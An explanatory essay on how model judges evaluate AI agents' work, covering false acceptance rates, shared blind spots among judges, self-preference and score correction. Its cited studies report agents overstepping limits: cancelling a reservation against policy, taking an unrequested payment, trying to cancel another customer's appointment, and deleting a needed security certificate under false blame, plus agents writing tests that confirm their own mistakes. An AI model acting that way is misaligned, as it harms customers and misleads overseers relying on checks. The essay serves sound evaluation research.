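With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the builder no longer needed sprints, and the evaluator checked the application only after the build. This time the builder was asked for a music production program. On its first inspection, the evaluator praised the design but found that users could not drag clips along the timeline. On its second, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. Such faults are easy to miss in a screenshot. The evaluator helped less with how the music sounded, because Claude cannot hear.

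### Most of a product owner's job

Together, the planner and the evaluator do most of what a product owner does. The planner decides what the product should contain and writes it down. The evaluator agrees on acceptance criteria with the builder, corrects the work and accepts or rejects it. Unlike many human proxies, the evaluator has real authority, because a sprint that fails goes back to the builder.

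The pair has no source of knowledge about the customer. Beyond the first few sentences, the planner has to guess what the customer wants, and the evaluator checks the work against those guesses. If the planner misunderstands the request, a strict evaluator will make sure the builder carries out the misunderstanding correctly. Developers working with a human proxy can at least ask where an answer came from.

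The finished game maker had a fault of this kind. Users had to create characters and objects before they could fill a level, but nothing on the screen indicated this, and Rajasekaran had to work it out by trial and error. The evaluator had clicked through the same program, but it was testing whether the program met its contract, and a program can meet its contract and still confuse the person who asked for it.

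The test was also unusually favorable because the same person tuned the evaluator and wanted the application. Customers who never read the logs will get an evaluator with somebody else's standards.

### False acceptance and false rejection

The false acceptance rate is the share of bad work that a model judge passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of good work that it fails. To measure these rates, researchers need a reference verdict on each piece of work, such as a human decision, a test result or the final state of a database.

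Many evaluations of judges report only agreement, the share of all verdicts that match the reference. If b is the share of the work that is bad, then

agreement = 1 − b × (false acceptance rate) − (1 − b) × (false rejection rate).

When the share of bad work, b, is small, the false acceptance rate hardly affects agreement. For example, suppose 90 out of 100 pieces of work are good and 10 are bad. A judge that passes everything agrees with the reference 90% of the time but detects no bad work. A judge that catches 8 of the 10 bad pieces but wrongly rejects 9 of the 90 good ones agrees only 89% of the time.

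The two mistakes also have different consequences, because a false acceptance leaves the customer with a bad product and a false rejection makes the agent redo work that was already right.

### Polite conversations with the wrong outcome

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) measured both rates on 2,160 episodes from the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench. The judge, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, read the conversation and the tool calls and decided whether the episode had succeeded. The reference verdict was the benchmark's score, which depends mainly on the final state of the database.

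The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it graded an episode twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's score only 56.2% of the time. Nearly all the disagreements were false acceptances. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that had failed (a false acceptance rate of 92.3%) and failed 17 of the 1,153 that had succeeded (a false rejection rate of 1.5%). A developer who tested only the judge's consistency would have missed these errors.

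The benchmark's score can also be wrong, so Im and a colleague labeled 120 of the episodes themselves without seeing the automatic verdicts. Their labels for whether the agent had handled the task correctly, weighted to represent all the episodes, matched the benchmark's score 81.8% of the time and the judge's verdict 58.4% of the time. The judge again passed about 92% of the work they had labeled incorrect.

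In one episode, a customer asked an airline agent to cancel a reservation that company policy did not allow it to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended pleasantly and the judge passed the episode. The two annotators found 11 episodes in which the agent had made a forbidden change like this and 55 in which it had done everything right. Im then gave these episodes in full to several judges, with and without the company's policy document.

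| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| gpt-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| gpt-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple check for database changes | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own score | 0 | 9 |

Giving the weaker judges the policy made almost no difference, so ignorance of the rules does not explain their leniency. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, caught every forbidden change once it had the policy, but it also rejected 40 of the 55 correct episodes. The policy made it stricter but no better at telling good work from bad. Eleven forbidden changes are too few to give exact rates, and all the judges came from one company, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

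The simple check is a short program that tests whether the agent changed the database when, and only when, the task called for it. It needs no language model, but somebody has to specify in advance which requests should lead to a change. It also doesn't check the change itself, so it passed all 25 episodes in which the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

Some of the difficulty is in the question, since even people disagree about whether an agent followed company policy. The two annotators agreed on 65% of episodes at first, and on 74% after they discussed the criteria and judged again. None of the automatic evaluators did better on this question than a rule that called every episode compliant.

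Good work can also fail because the judge receives incomplete evidence. In some episodes, Im had a model check each database change before it took effect. In one retail episode, this checker rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it could not confirm that the order was still pending. The order's status appeared about 950 characters into the record, but the surrounding program passed on only the first 800 characters of each message, so a better judge would have had the same problem. After the repeated rejections, the system blocked the change and ended the episode.

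### Faults that the judge noticed and nobody acted on

A judge's observation is useful only if the rest of the pipeline uses it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. Its developers test it with automatically generated conversations, and a model judge marks each one on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalized its service. The judge can also note a suspected bug.

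A thorough human review of the transcripts found faults that the automatic system had missed. In 31 conversations, reviewers found nine recurring fault patterns, of which the system had caught two. In a larger batch of 100, which included those 31, reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects, but the system had not marked any conversation as failed.

One possible explanation is that the judge did not detect the faults. Zhang and colleagues report that the system did best with faults visible in a single message, such as an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language. It did worst with faults that could be found only by comparing several messages. In one conversation, the customer asked what was in the cart, then mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. To tell whether the agent responded safely, a judge has to check the allergy against the drinks already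 in the cart.

Another explanation is that the judge detected a fault that the rubric had no category for. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a suspected-bug note on 125. According to a keyword search, 114 of these notes were about the cart or order confirmation. The rubric had no criterion for either, and the judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. Half of the 30 fault patterns people found across the project were in areas the rubric did not cover.

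Finally, the judge's marks did not affect the release check, the program that decides whether a conversation passes. This check fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, does not respond or breaks a fixed rule, so none of the 125 notes could have caused a failure. The British bank with the green status reports had a similar problem. A human proxy without authority can at least complain to someone, while the judge could only write notes.

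The result of 0 out of 23 therefore mostly reflects a missing connection in the software and does not measure how well the judge detects faults. Adding that connection might not have been enough, because Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many of the judge's notes were correct. When two people independently checked a sample of 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, while the judge had written bug notes on more than half of the 220. If the two sets of conversations were similar, many of the judge's notes may have been false alarms, and a release check based on them would have blocked a lot of good work. The researchers suggest adding the missing criteria and showing the judge how the cart changes during the conversation, but have not tested either.

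### When the judge has a narrow question

Model judges can do much better when the question is narrow. *CRM-Agent-Bench*, by Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), has 555 tasks in areas such as customer support, payments and travel. Ordinary code checks which tools the agent used, in what order and with what effect on the records. The model judge only decides whether the agent told the customer what it was supposed to, based on the agent's messages, the task instruction and a short list of task-specific criteria.

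Three people rated 108 of these decisions, with two people rating each, and the two agreed on 96. The judge matched their verdict on 92 of those. It passed none of the 38 replies that both people had rejected and failed 4 of the 58 that both had accepted, so in this sample its false acceptance rate was zero and its false rejection rate was about 7%.

These figures may overstate the judge's accuracy, since they leave out the 12 replies on which people disagreed, which were probably the hardest. The sample also contained more failures than usual, so 92 out of 96 is not an estimate of the judge's accuracy on the whole benchmark. Still, this judge performed very differently from the one in Im's study, which passed nearly everything, probably because it is much easier to check a message against a short list of required contents than to judge whether an entire episode went well.

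The narrow question also leaves out much of the agent's work. In a separate test of six agents, the judge accepted 2,195 replies, but the code checks failed the agent's work in 252 of those cases, or 11.5%. Usually the agent had skipped a required step. In one case, it took two payments and sent two receipts but never made the two required entries in the audit log. In another, it twice tried to cancel a different customer's appointment, and only the scheduling system's safeguard stopped it. The judge accepted the agent's messages in both cases, which may have been the right decision based on the messages alone.

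Checks written in code also miss errors. In an audit of 16 cases picked to probe these checks, a person rejected two that the code had accepted. In one, the agent took an extra $55 payment after the customer had asked only for a receipt, and the code did not check the number of payments.

### What a false rejection can cost

A false rejection does harm when it leads the agent to change correct work, as it often does. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 365 tasks in which the agent's work was already correct, then wrongly blamed that work for a later problem. The project files contained evidence supporting the work, but the facts needed to settle the matter were on outside systems that the agent could not reach. The right response was to leave the work in place and ask for the missing evidence.

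The agents damaged correct work in 12.5% of runs with Claude Sonnet 5, the most robust of the models, and in 60.06% with MiniMax-M2.7. In one task, an infrastructure manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that the site needed a certificate for secure connections and that there was no replacement, but it removed the certificate anyway, which broke those connections. Weaker models tended to admit fault and then make a harmful change, while stronger ones often made the change after finding evidence that their work was right.

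The accusations in this experiment came from messages and project files, not from a model judge, so these rates cannot be applied directly to an acceptance pipeline. The accusations also did not specify a change, whereas a judge usually points to a particular criterion, which might help an agent notice that the judge is wrong or might lead it straight to a harmful change. In Im's study, an agent did give in to a mistaken checker. The checker had not received the part of the conversation in which the customer proved their identity, so it kept rejecting valid cancellations and returns until the agent gave up on them.

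Mao and colleagues also tested ways to limit the damage, using two of the more vulnerable models. Without protection, these models damaged correct work in 41.9% of runs. A written rule requiring them to find new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work reduced this to 13.2%. Software that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed again reduced it to 11.9%. With similar protection, a judge in an acceptance pipeline would have to supply something the agent can check, such as a failing test or the exact steps that produce the bug, before the agent changes work that has already passed.

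### Judging as a reasonable client

In all these studies, the reference verdict covers a fairly small piece of work, but *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses whole freelance projects, such as an animated advertisement or a set of architectural drawings. Each of its 240 projects includes a client's brief, input files and the work that a professional delivered. Three people compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided by majority whether "a reasonable client" would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work.

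The researchers first tried detailed rubrics for each project but dropped them because work, especially in design, could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. The reviewers instead made an overall judgment and gave written reasons, which took 11.4 minutes on average. If people could not write adequate rubrics for such projects, a model judge that depends on a rubric is at a disadvantage.

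The reviewers agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but even the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. Two reviewers who each accepted 3% of the work at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The real reviewers were not guessing, but their agreement is mostly evidence that they could recognize clear failures. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as agents produced more complex work.

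Agents have improved since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best success rate of 15.8%, achieved by Claude Fable 5. It also reports a direct test of a model judge in the client's place. The judge was an agent that opened the files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the work. The researchers set its threshold so that it accepted about the same share of the older models' work as people had, roughly 3%, and then applied it to two newer models.

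| Agent | Accepted by people | Accepted by the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models nearly as people did, so it could still show which agents were better, but it was a poor substitute for the client. Even if it accepted every GPT-5.5 project that people accepted, about 65% of the projects it passed were ones that people had rejected. A false acceptance rate of only about 12% is enough to produce that share, because when most of the work is bad, a judge can reject nearly all of the bad work and still accept more bad projects than good ones.

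The Center for AI Safety attributes the judge's leniency to its difficulty in operating professional software. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive AI-generated image of a redesigned bathroom, but the actual 3D model was crude and did not match it. A reviewer has to open and inspect the 3D model to discover this, which current agents do unreliably, so the judge has some of the same weaknesses as the agents it grades. The threshold may have seemed right for the older models because their failures were easier to see.

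### Tests, maintainers and disagreement among people

Developers often check a judge against automated tests, so it matters how well passing a test predicts that a person would accept the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent gets credit on this benchmark if its patch, a proposed change to the code, passes the tests. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 patches by five models. The patches addressed 95 of the problems, from three projects, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

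To see how consistent the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, meaning accepted into the main code. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. On average, the adjusted merge rate was about 24 percentage points below the test score, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment.

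Some of the rejected patches passed the tests but did not fix the reported problem. Others broke other parts of the program or did not meet the project's code standards. A test finds only the faults its author thought of, and a maintainer also has to maintain the code after accepting it.

METR's 24-point gap is between people's judgments and test results. The study did not include a model judge, so it does not measure how far one departs from a maintainer, but a judge that matched the tests perfectly could still accept a good deal of work that a maintainer would refuse. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human contributor normally revises the patch after getting comments.

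The 68% matters for anyone who uses human decisions to check a judge. A model judge that approved all of these merged patches would have agreed with the projects' original decisions every time, but with METR's maintainers only 68% of the time. Many of the maintainers' rejections probably reflected personal standards, because they rated most of the merged patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. They were also reviewing old problems without their usual automated checks, which may have contributed.

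## When the agent and its judge share blind spots

A judge's false acceptance rate is an average over many kinds of defects. Each agent produces some kinds more often than others, and if the judge tends to miss those same kinds, it will accept that agent's bad work at a higher rate than the average.

Suppose 20% of an agent's deliverables have a defect and the judge misses 30% of defects. Then 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% of all deliverables pass with a defect. If the judge instead misses 70% of this agent's defects, 14% of deliverables pass with one. The same judge can have both miss rates, so a developer who tested it on another agent's work might measure 30% and not find out that the rate for this agent is 70%.

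### What extra judges add

Adding judges can reduce the number of defects that reach the customer. For example, if 200 of 1,000 deliverables are defective, three judges that each miss 30% of defects would each miss 60. If all three must approve a deliverable and their misses are independent, a defect gets through with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, so the customer receives about 5 defective deliverables.

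Now suppose all three judges always miss the same 50 defects, and each also misses 10 of the other 150 at random. Each judge still misses 60, so testing them one at a time would show no difference, but together they now pass about 50.

| Rule for accepting work | Defects passed, independent judges | Defects passed, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One judge approves | 60 | 60 |
| At least two of three approve | 43 | 52 |
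| All three approve | 5 | 50 |

Requiring all three to approve also increases false rejections. If each judge wrongly fails 10% of good work, three independent judges will block 27% of it. A majority vote avoids most of these rejections, but if each judge misses 70% of an agent's defects, the vote will miss 78% of them even when the judges' misses are independent, which is worse than using a single judge.

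Researchers often describe a panel by its effective number of votes,

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that the judges are always wrong on the same items. In the example with the shared blind spot, ρ is about 0.78, so the three judges are worth about 1.2 independent votes. However many judges join the panel, the number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/ρ unless the newcomers lower the average correlation.

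### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

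Some of this agreement may not come from shared flaws, since certain wrong answers are plausible to anyone, and two accurate models will make the same "mistake" if the answer key is wrong. But shared errors clearly affected judging when Kim and colleagues also used a model's own answers as the key for grading other models. The judge overestimated weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same error. It underestimated stronger ones.

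Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called CAPA, which corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For example, two independent models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65.3% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3). If two models with those accuracies agree on 80%, their CAPA is about 0.42, or (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653). The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

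Nine models then judged free-text answers from 39 models without seeing an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model from Meta 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

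Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. If the trend holds, judges will become less independent of the agents they check as both improve.

These studies used models that are now old, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found even stronger dependence among recent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, each picked the better of two responses about 92% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Adjusting for question difficulty barely changed the correlation among leading models on this test, so hard questions do not explain the shared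 errors.

Two other studies measured larger panels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine judges (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 judge configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
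| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The number of effective votes does not determine whether a panel is worth having. The *SynthAVE* panel was more accurate than any of its judges. Kohli's panel got 72.0% right, no better than its best judge, although independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges on Kohli's panel agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The reference verdicts were the majority answers of 100 people, who often disagreed with each other, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.7 effective votes.

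The mixed panel in the last row is more independent because small models make different mistakes from leading ones, but they also make more mistakes. On the test behind these figures, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models on their own. On a second test, which covered the safety of responses, the mixed panel did better, scoring 71.3% against 68.0%.

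### Favoring one's own writing

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own output, is a different problem from shared blind spots. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues linked it to self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from other text. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examines two other possible sources, writing style and data from the later stages of training, and uses them to try to reduce the bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels naming the judge or another model as the author also bias verdicts, in both directions.

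*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may prefer its own text because that text is better. This makes self-preference hard to measure, so a fair test needs an outside measure of quality.

The multiple-choice results of Kim and colleagues help separate the two problems. An answer such as "C" has no style to recognize, yet a judge still gave too much credit to models from its own company. Hiding the author's name or rewriting the text might therefore reduce self-preference, but it would not help if the agent and the judge both misunderstood what the customer wanted.

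### People make the same mistakes too

Engineers once hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program and using the output that most versions agreed on. This works best if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do, using programs written by 27 students at two universities. The students worked separately, but from the same specification, and each wrote a program that decides whether radar signals justify launching an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran every program on a million more.

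The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such tests. Some parts of the problem were easy for people to get wrong in the same way. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't always true with a computer's limited precision. Others forgot one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson found no fault in the specification that would explain these errors, and the common faults they had analyzed all occurred at both universities.

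Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently. Many agents used the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. The same mistake appeared across programming languages and models from different companies.

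Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 tests for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The vote removed mistakes that only one program had made, but a group in which two programs shared a mistake could still fail on as many as 419 tests.

These experiments show that people share errors too, but not whether they share more or fewer than language models do. Kohli estimates that panels of people provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on his questions. But he got this figure by drawing answers at random from the pooled responses, without tracking individual people, so it is weak evidence of how real human panels behave.

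Human proxies may come to share a team's assumptions, but they usually bring some experience from outside the project, as the chemist on the mass spectrometer project did. A second copy of the agent's model has the same training as the agent, so it has more information about the customer only if somebody provides it.

### One model in every role

When the same model writes the specification, builds the product and accepts it, a single misunderstanding can pass every check. *claimcheck* (2026) gives the example of a customer who asks for a program that sorts a list. The specification requires the output to be in order but doesn't require it to contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and could even be mathematically proved to meet it.

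The same can happen when an agent writes its own tests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) studied agents that wrote programs for calculating how materials deform, and classified the cases in which the agents' own checks were inadequate. In 28.5% of these, the program and the expected results shared an error or an untested assumption. In one task, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a property of the material and used the same misinterpretation to calculate the expected answers. The program passed Kimi K3's tests but failed four of the five benchmark checks.

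A model judge is more likely to miss faults when it has seen the finished code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) collected faulty programs written by five language models, leaving out those with obvious faults. Tests that the models wrote before any code existed detected about 25% of the faults. Tests written after the faulty code detected only 14%, and asking the models to reason step by step did not help. Faulty code can lead a model to treat what the program does as what it should do. But even the tests written first missed about three-quarters of the faults, so writing tests without seeing the code cannot make up for weak testing.

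### Asking a different model

The simplest remedy is to use a judge from another company. *The End of Code Review*, a 2026 paper arguing that agents can replace human reviewers, proposes accepting a change only if several different agents agree on it. The correlations above suggest that such agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, and a second reviewed each solution and could rewrite it but not run it. The table shows the share of problems solved in the end.

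| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by Codex GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review helped Codex considerably, but Codex's review of Claude's work fixed 3 solutions and broke 13. A reviewer from another company therefore helped only when it was the stronger model at these problems. Claude working alone did slightly better than Codex with Claude's review, at about half the cost.

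In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) also had difficulty separating the effect of a reviewer's independence from that of its ability. He had models look for 150 errors planted in code and documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer.

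Changing what a reviewer sees may matter more than using one from another company. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) planted 46 faults in three small services and compared the builder's tests with those of a separate verifier that had not seen the builder's conversation, code or tests. The verifier detected more faults, although it occasionally expected the wrong result. Using a verifier from another company did not improve detection further.

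However, planted errors may be a poor test of this remedy. They show whether a reviewer is thorough, but they don't come from the builder's own misunderstandings, which a judge from the same family is most likely to share. A different model could be more useful against such misunderstandings than Song's or Sion and April's results suggest.

### Getting evidence from elsewhere

A judge can be more independent if it is not told what it is supposed to find. In *claimcheck*, one model reads only the specification and describes in plain English what it requires, and a second model compares this description with the customer's request. For the sorting program, the first model would describe an output in the right order and would have no reason to assume that it also contains the original items. A judge that had just read "sort a list" might read that missing requirement into the specification.

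Running the product provides evidence that does not depend on how a model reads the code. The evaluator in Anthropic's application-building system tended to be lenient, but when it tried the record button, it found that the button recorded nothing. But running a program helps only if the judge knows what should happen. Kimi K3 also ran its tests, and they passed because their expected answers were wrong in the same way as the program.

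The expected answers therefore have to come from somewhere else, and the customer is often the best source. An engineer who needs a program to calculate deformation could supply one measurement from a real test, and a shop could supply some past orders with the correct refunds. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit. A judge that relies only on reference answers can make the opposite mistake and fail correct work that those answers don't cover, so the customer's examples should not be its only criterion.

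Customers can also settle questions that the specification leaves open. Sion and April propose a contract, approved by a person before the work begins, that lists what the developers must demonstrate and any open questions. In their example, users of a service may read only their own documents, and one open question is whether an administrator may read everybody's. A panel of models could agree on an answer, but the right answer depends on what the customer wants.

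## Comparing agents with a model judge and a few human verdicts

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new version of its agent is better than the current one. The customer has time to check a few dozen results. A model judge can check thousands, but it makes mistakes. Using the same judge and the same tasks for both versions makes the comparison reliable only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both versions' work. If the rates differ, the worse version may score higher.

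### Working back from the judge's score

Let p be an agent's true success rate, meaning the share of its work that the customer would accept, and let q be the share that the judge passes. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of good work that the judge passes. FPR, the false positive rate, is another name for the false acceptance rate. Then

q = FPR + (TPR − FPR)p.

An agent's score ranges from the judge's false positive rate (FPR), if the agent always fails, to the judge's true positive rate (TPR), if it always succeeds. If a judge passes 90% of good work and 30% of bad work, all scores fall between 30% and 90%. This judge overrates agents that succeed less than 75% of the time and underrates those that succeed more often.

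Solving the equation for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to use an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. They estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set of results that both a person and the judge have graded. The correction fails if the judge passes everything, as the release check that Zhang and colleagues studied did, because good and bad agents then get the same score.

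Calibration takes many human verdicts. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 verdicts produce a 95% confidence interval about 10 percentage points wide. (A 95% interval is a range calculated so that it contains the true value in about 95% of repeated samples.) But the agent's corrected success rate in that example is zero, which is unusually easy to estimate. For an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, with a judge that passes 85% of good work and 30% of bad work, their formula gives an interval about 20 points wide with 200 verdicts. Narrowing it to 10 points would take about 800 verdicts.

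Lee and colleagues show that we can calibrate the judge once and reuse its error rates for every new version of the agent if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the work is correct, not on which agent produced it.

### When the error rates change with the agent

In the following invented case, the new agent is no better than the old one, but the judge is less likely to recognize its bad work.

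| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Good work that the judge passes (TPR) | 85% | 85% |
| Bad work that the judge passes (FPR) | 30% | 45% |
| Judge's score | 63% | 69% |
| Score corrected with the old agent's error rates | 60% | 71% |
| Score corrected with each agent's own error rates | 60% | 60% |

The raw scores show a false gain of 6 points. Correcting the new agent's score with the old agent's error rates increases the false gain to 11 points, because the correction divides by TPR − FPR, which is 0.55 for the old agent. This division is meant to undo the way the judge shrinks real differences, but it magnifies false ones by the same factor. With a weaker judge whose TPR − FPR was 0.20, a false gain of 6 points would become 30.

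*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an extreme case of this with two real models. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, could hardly distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that assumed the same judge error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. A developer relying on that result would have been confident that the less accurate model was better. Using separate error rates for each model widened the interval to between 64 points behind and 53 points ahead, which is too wide to show which model was better.

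Fiedler recommends comparing TPR − FPR between the two models before sharing a calibration set. In biology, this check would have given a clear warning. In math, the two models were practically tied and their TPR − FPR did not clearly differ, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The check is therefore not enough when two models are close.

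### Thirty-five coding agents

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measures how much a judge's error rates vary between agents that developers have released. The study covers 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems that METR's maintainers also reviewed. All 35 use the same simple software for reading files and running commands, but most differ in the language model that controls it. For 250 problems, Li asked model judges whether each agent's patch solved the problem. The judges saw the problem description and the patch, but not the tests, whose results served as the reference verdicts.

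Li also chose 20 pairs of successive versions before seeing the judges' verdicts. For each pair, the comparison error is the difference between the improvement measured by the judge and the improvement measured by the tests. The last two columns show the average size of this error, first with the judge's raw scores and then after correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates.

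| Judge | Bad patches passed, median agent | Bad patches passed, range across agents | Good patches failed, median agent | Comparison error, raw | Comparison error, reused calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% | 3.3 points | 20.3 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% | 2.9 points | 21.8 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% | 5.1 points | 16.5 points |

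Across the three judges, reusing the old calibration increased the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. Some increase is expected even when a judge treats all versions alike, because the correction also magnifies random noise. In simulations of such judges, the error grew to about 1.7 times its original size, but in the real data it grew to more than five times. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, became unavailable before it had graded all the patches. On those it graded, reusing the calibration increased its error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points, so the damage depends heavily on the judge.

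The judges passed bad patches from strong agents more often than bad patches from weak ones. For a fair comparison, Li compared each agent's failed patches with other agents' failed patches for the same problem. An agent's success rate correlated with how readily the judge passed its failed patches, at 0.76 to 0.87 depending on the judge. The false acceptance rate was 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. The judges also passed more of the stronger agents' good patches, but by a smaller margin, so they were worse at telling good patches from bad ones when the agent was strong. Li later found the same pattern in eight versions of another coding agent, OpenHands, on the same 250 problems.

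This association is observational, so it does not show that making an agent more capable causes the judge to miss more of its faults. The stronger agents also tend to be newer and may write in a different style. Some of their "failed" patches may also be correct and the tests wrong. To check this, Li gave a separate model the maintainers' fix and asked it to review 175 failed patches that most of the judges had passed. The reviewing model disagreed with the tests on 23%, but no more often for strong agents than for weak ones. No person has reviewed these patches yet, and the model may make the same mistakes as the judges.

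Whatever the cause, the association shows that a judge's error rates on an older, weaker agent poorly predict its error rates on the version a team is about to release. The new version will often be stronger, so the judge's errors will tend to favor it.

### What this does to release decisions

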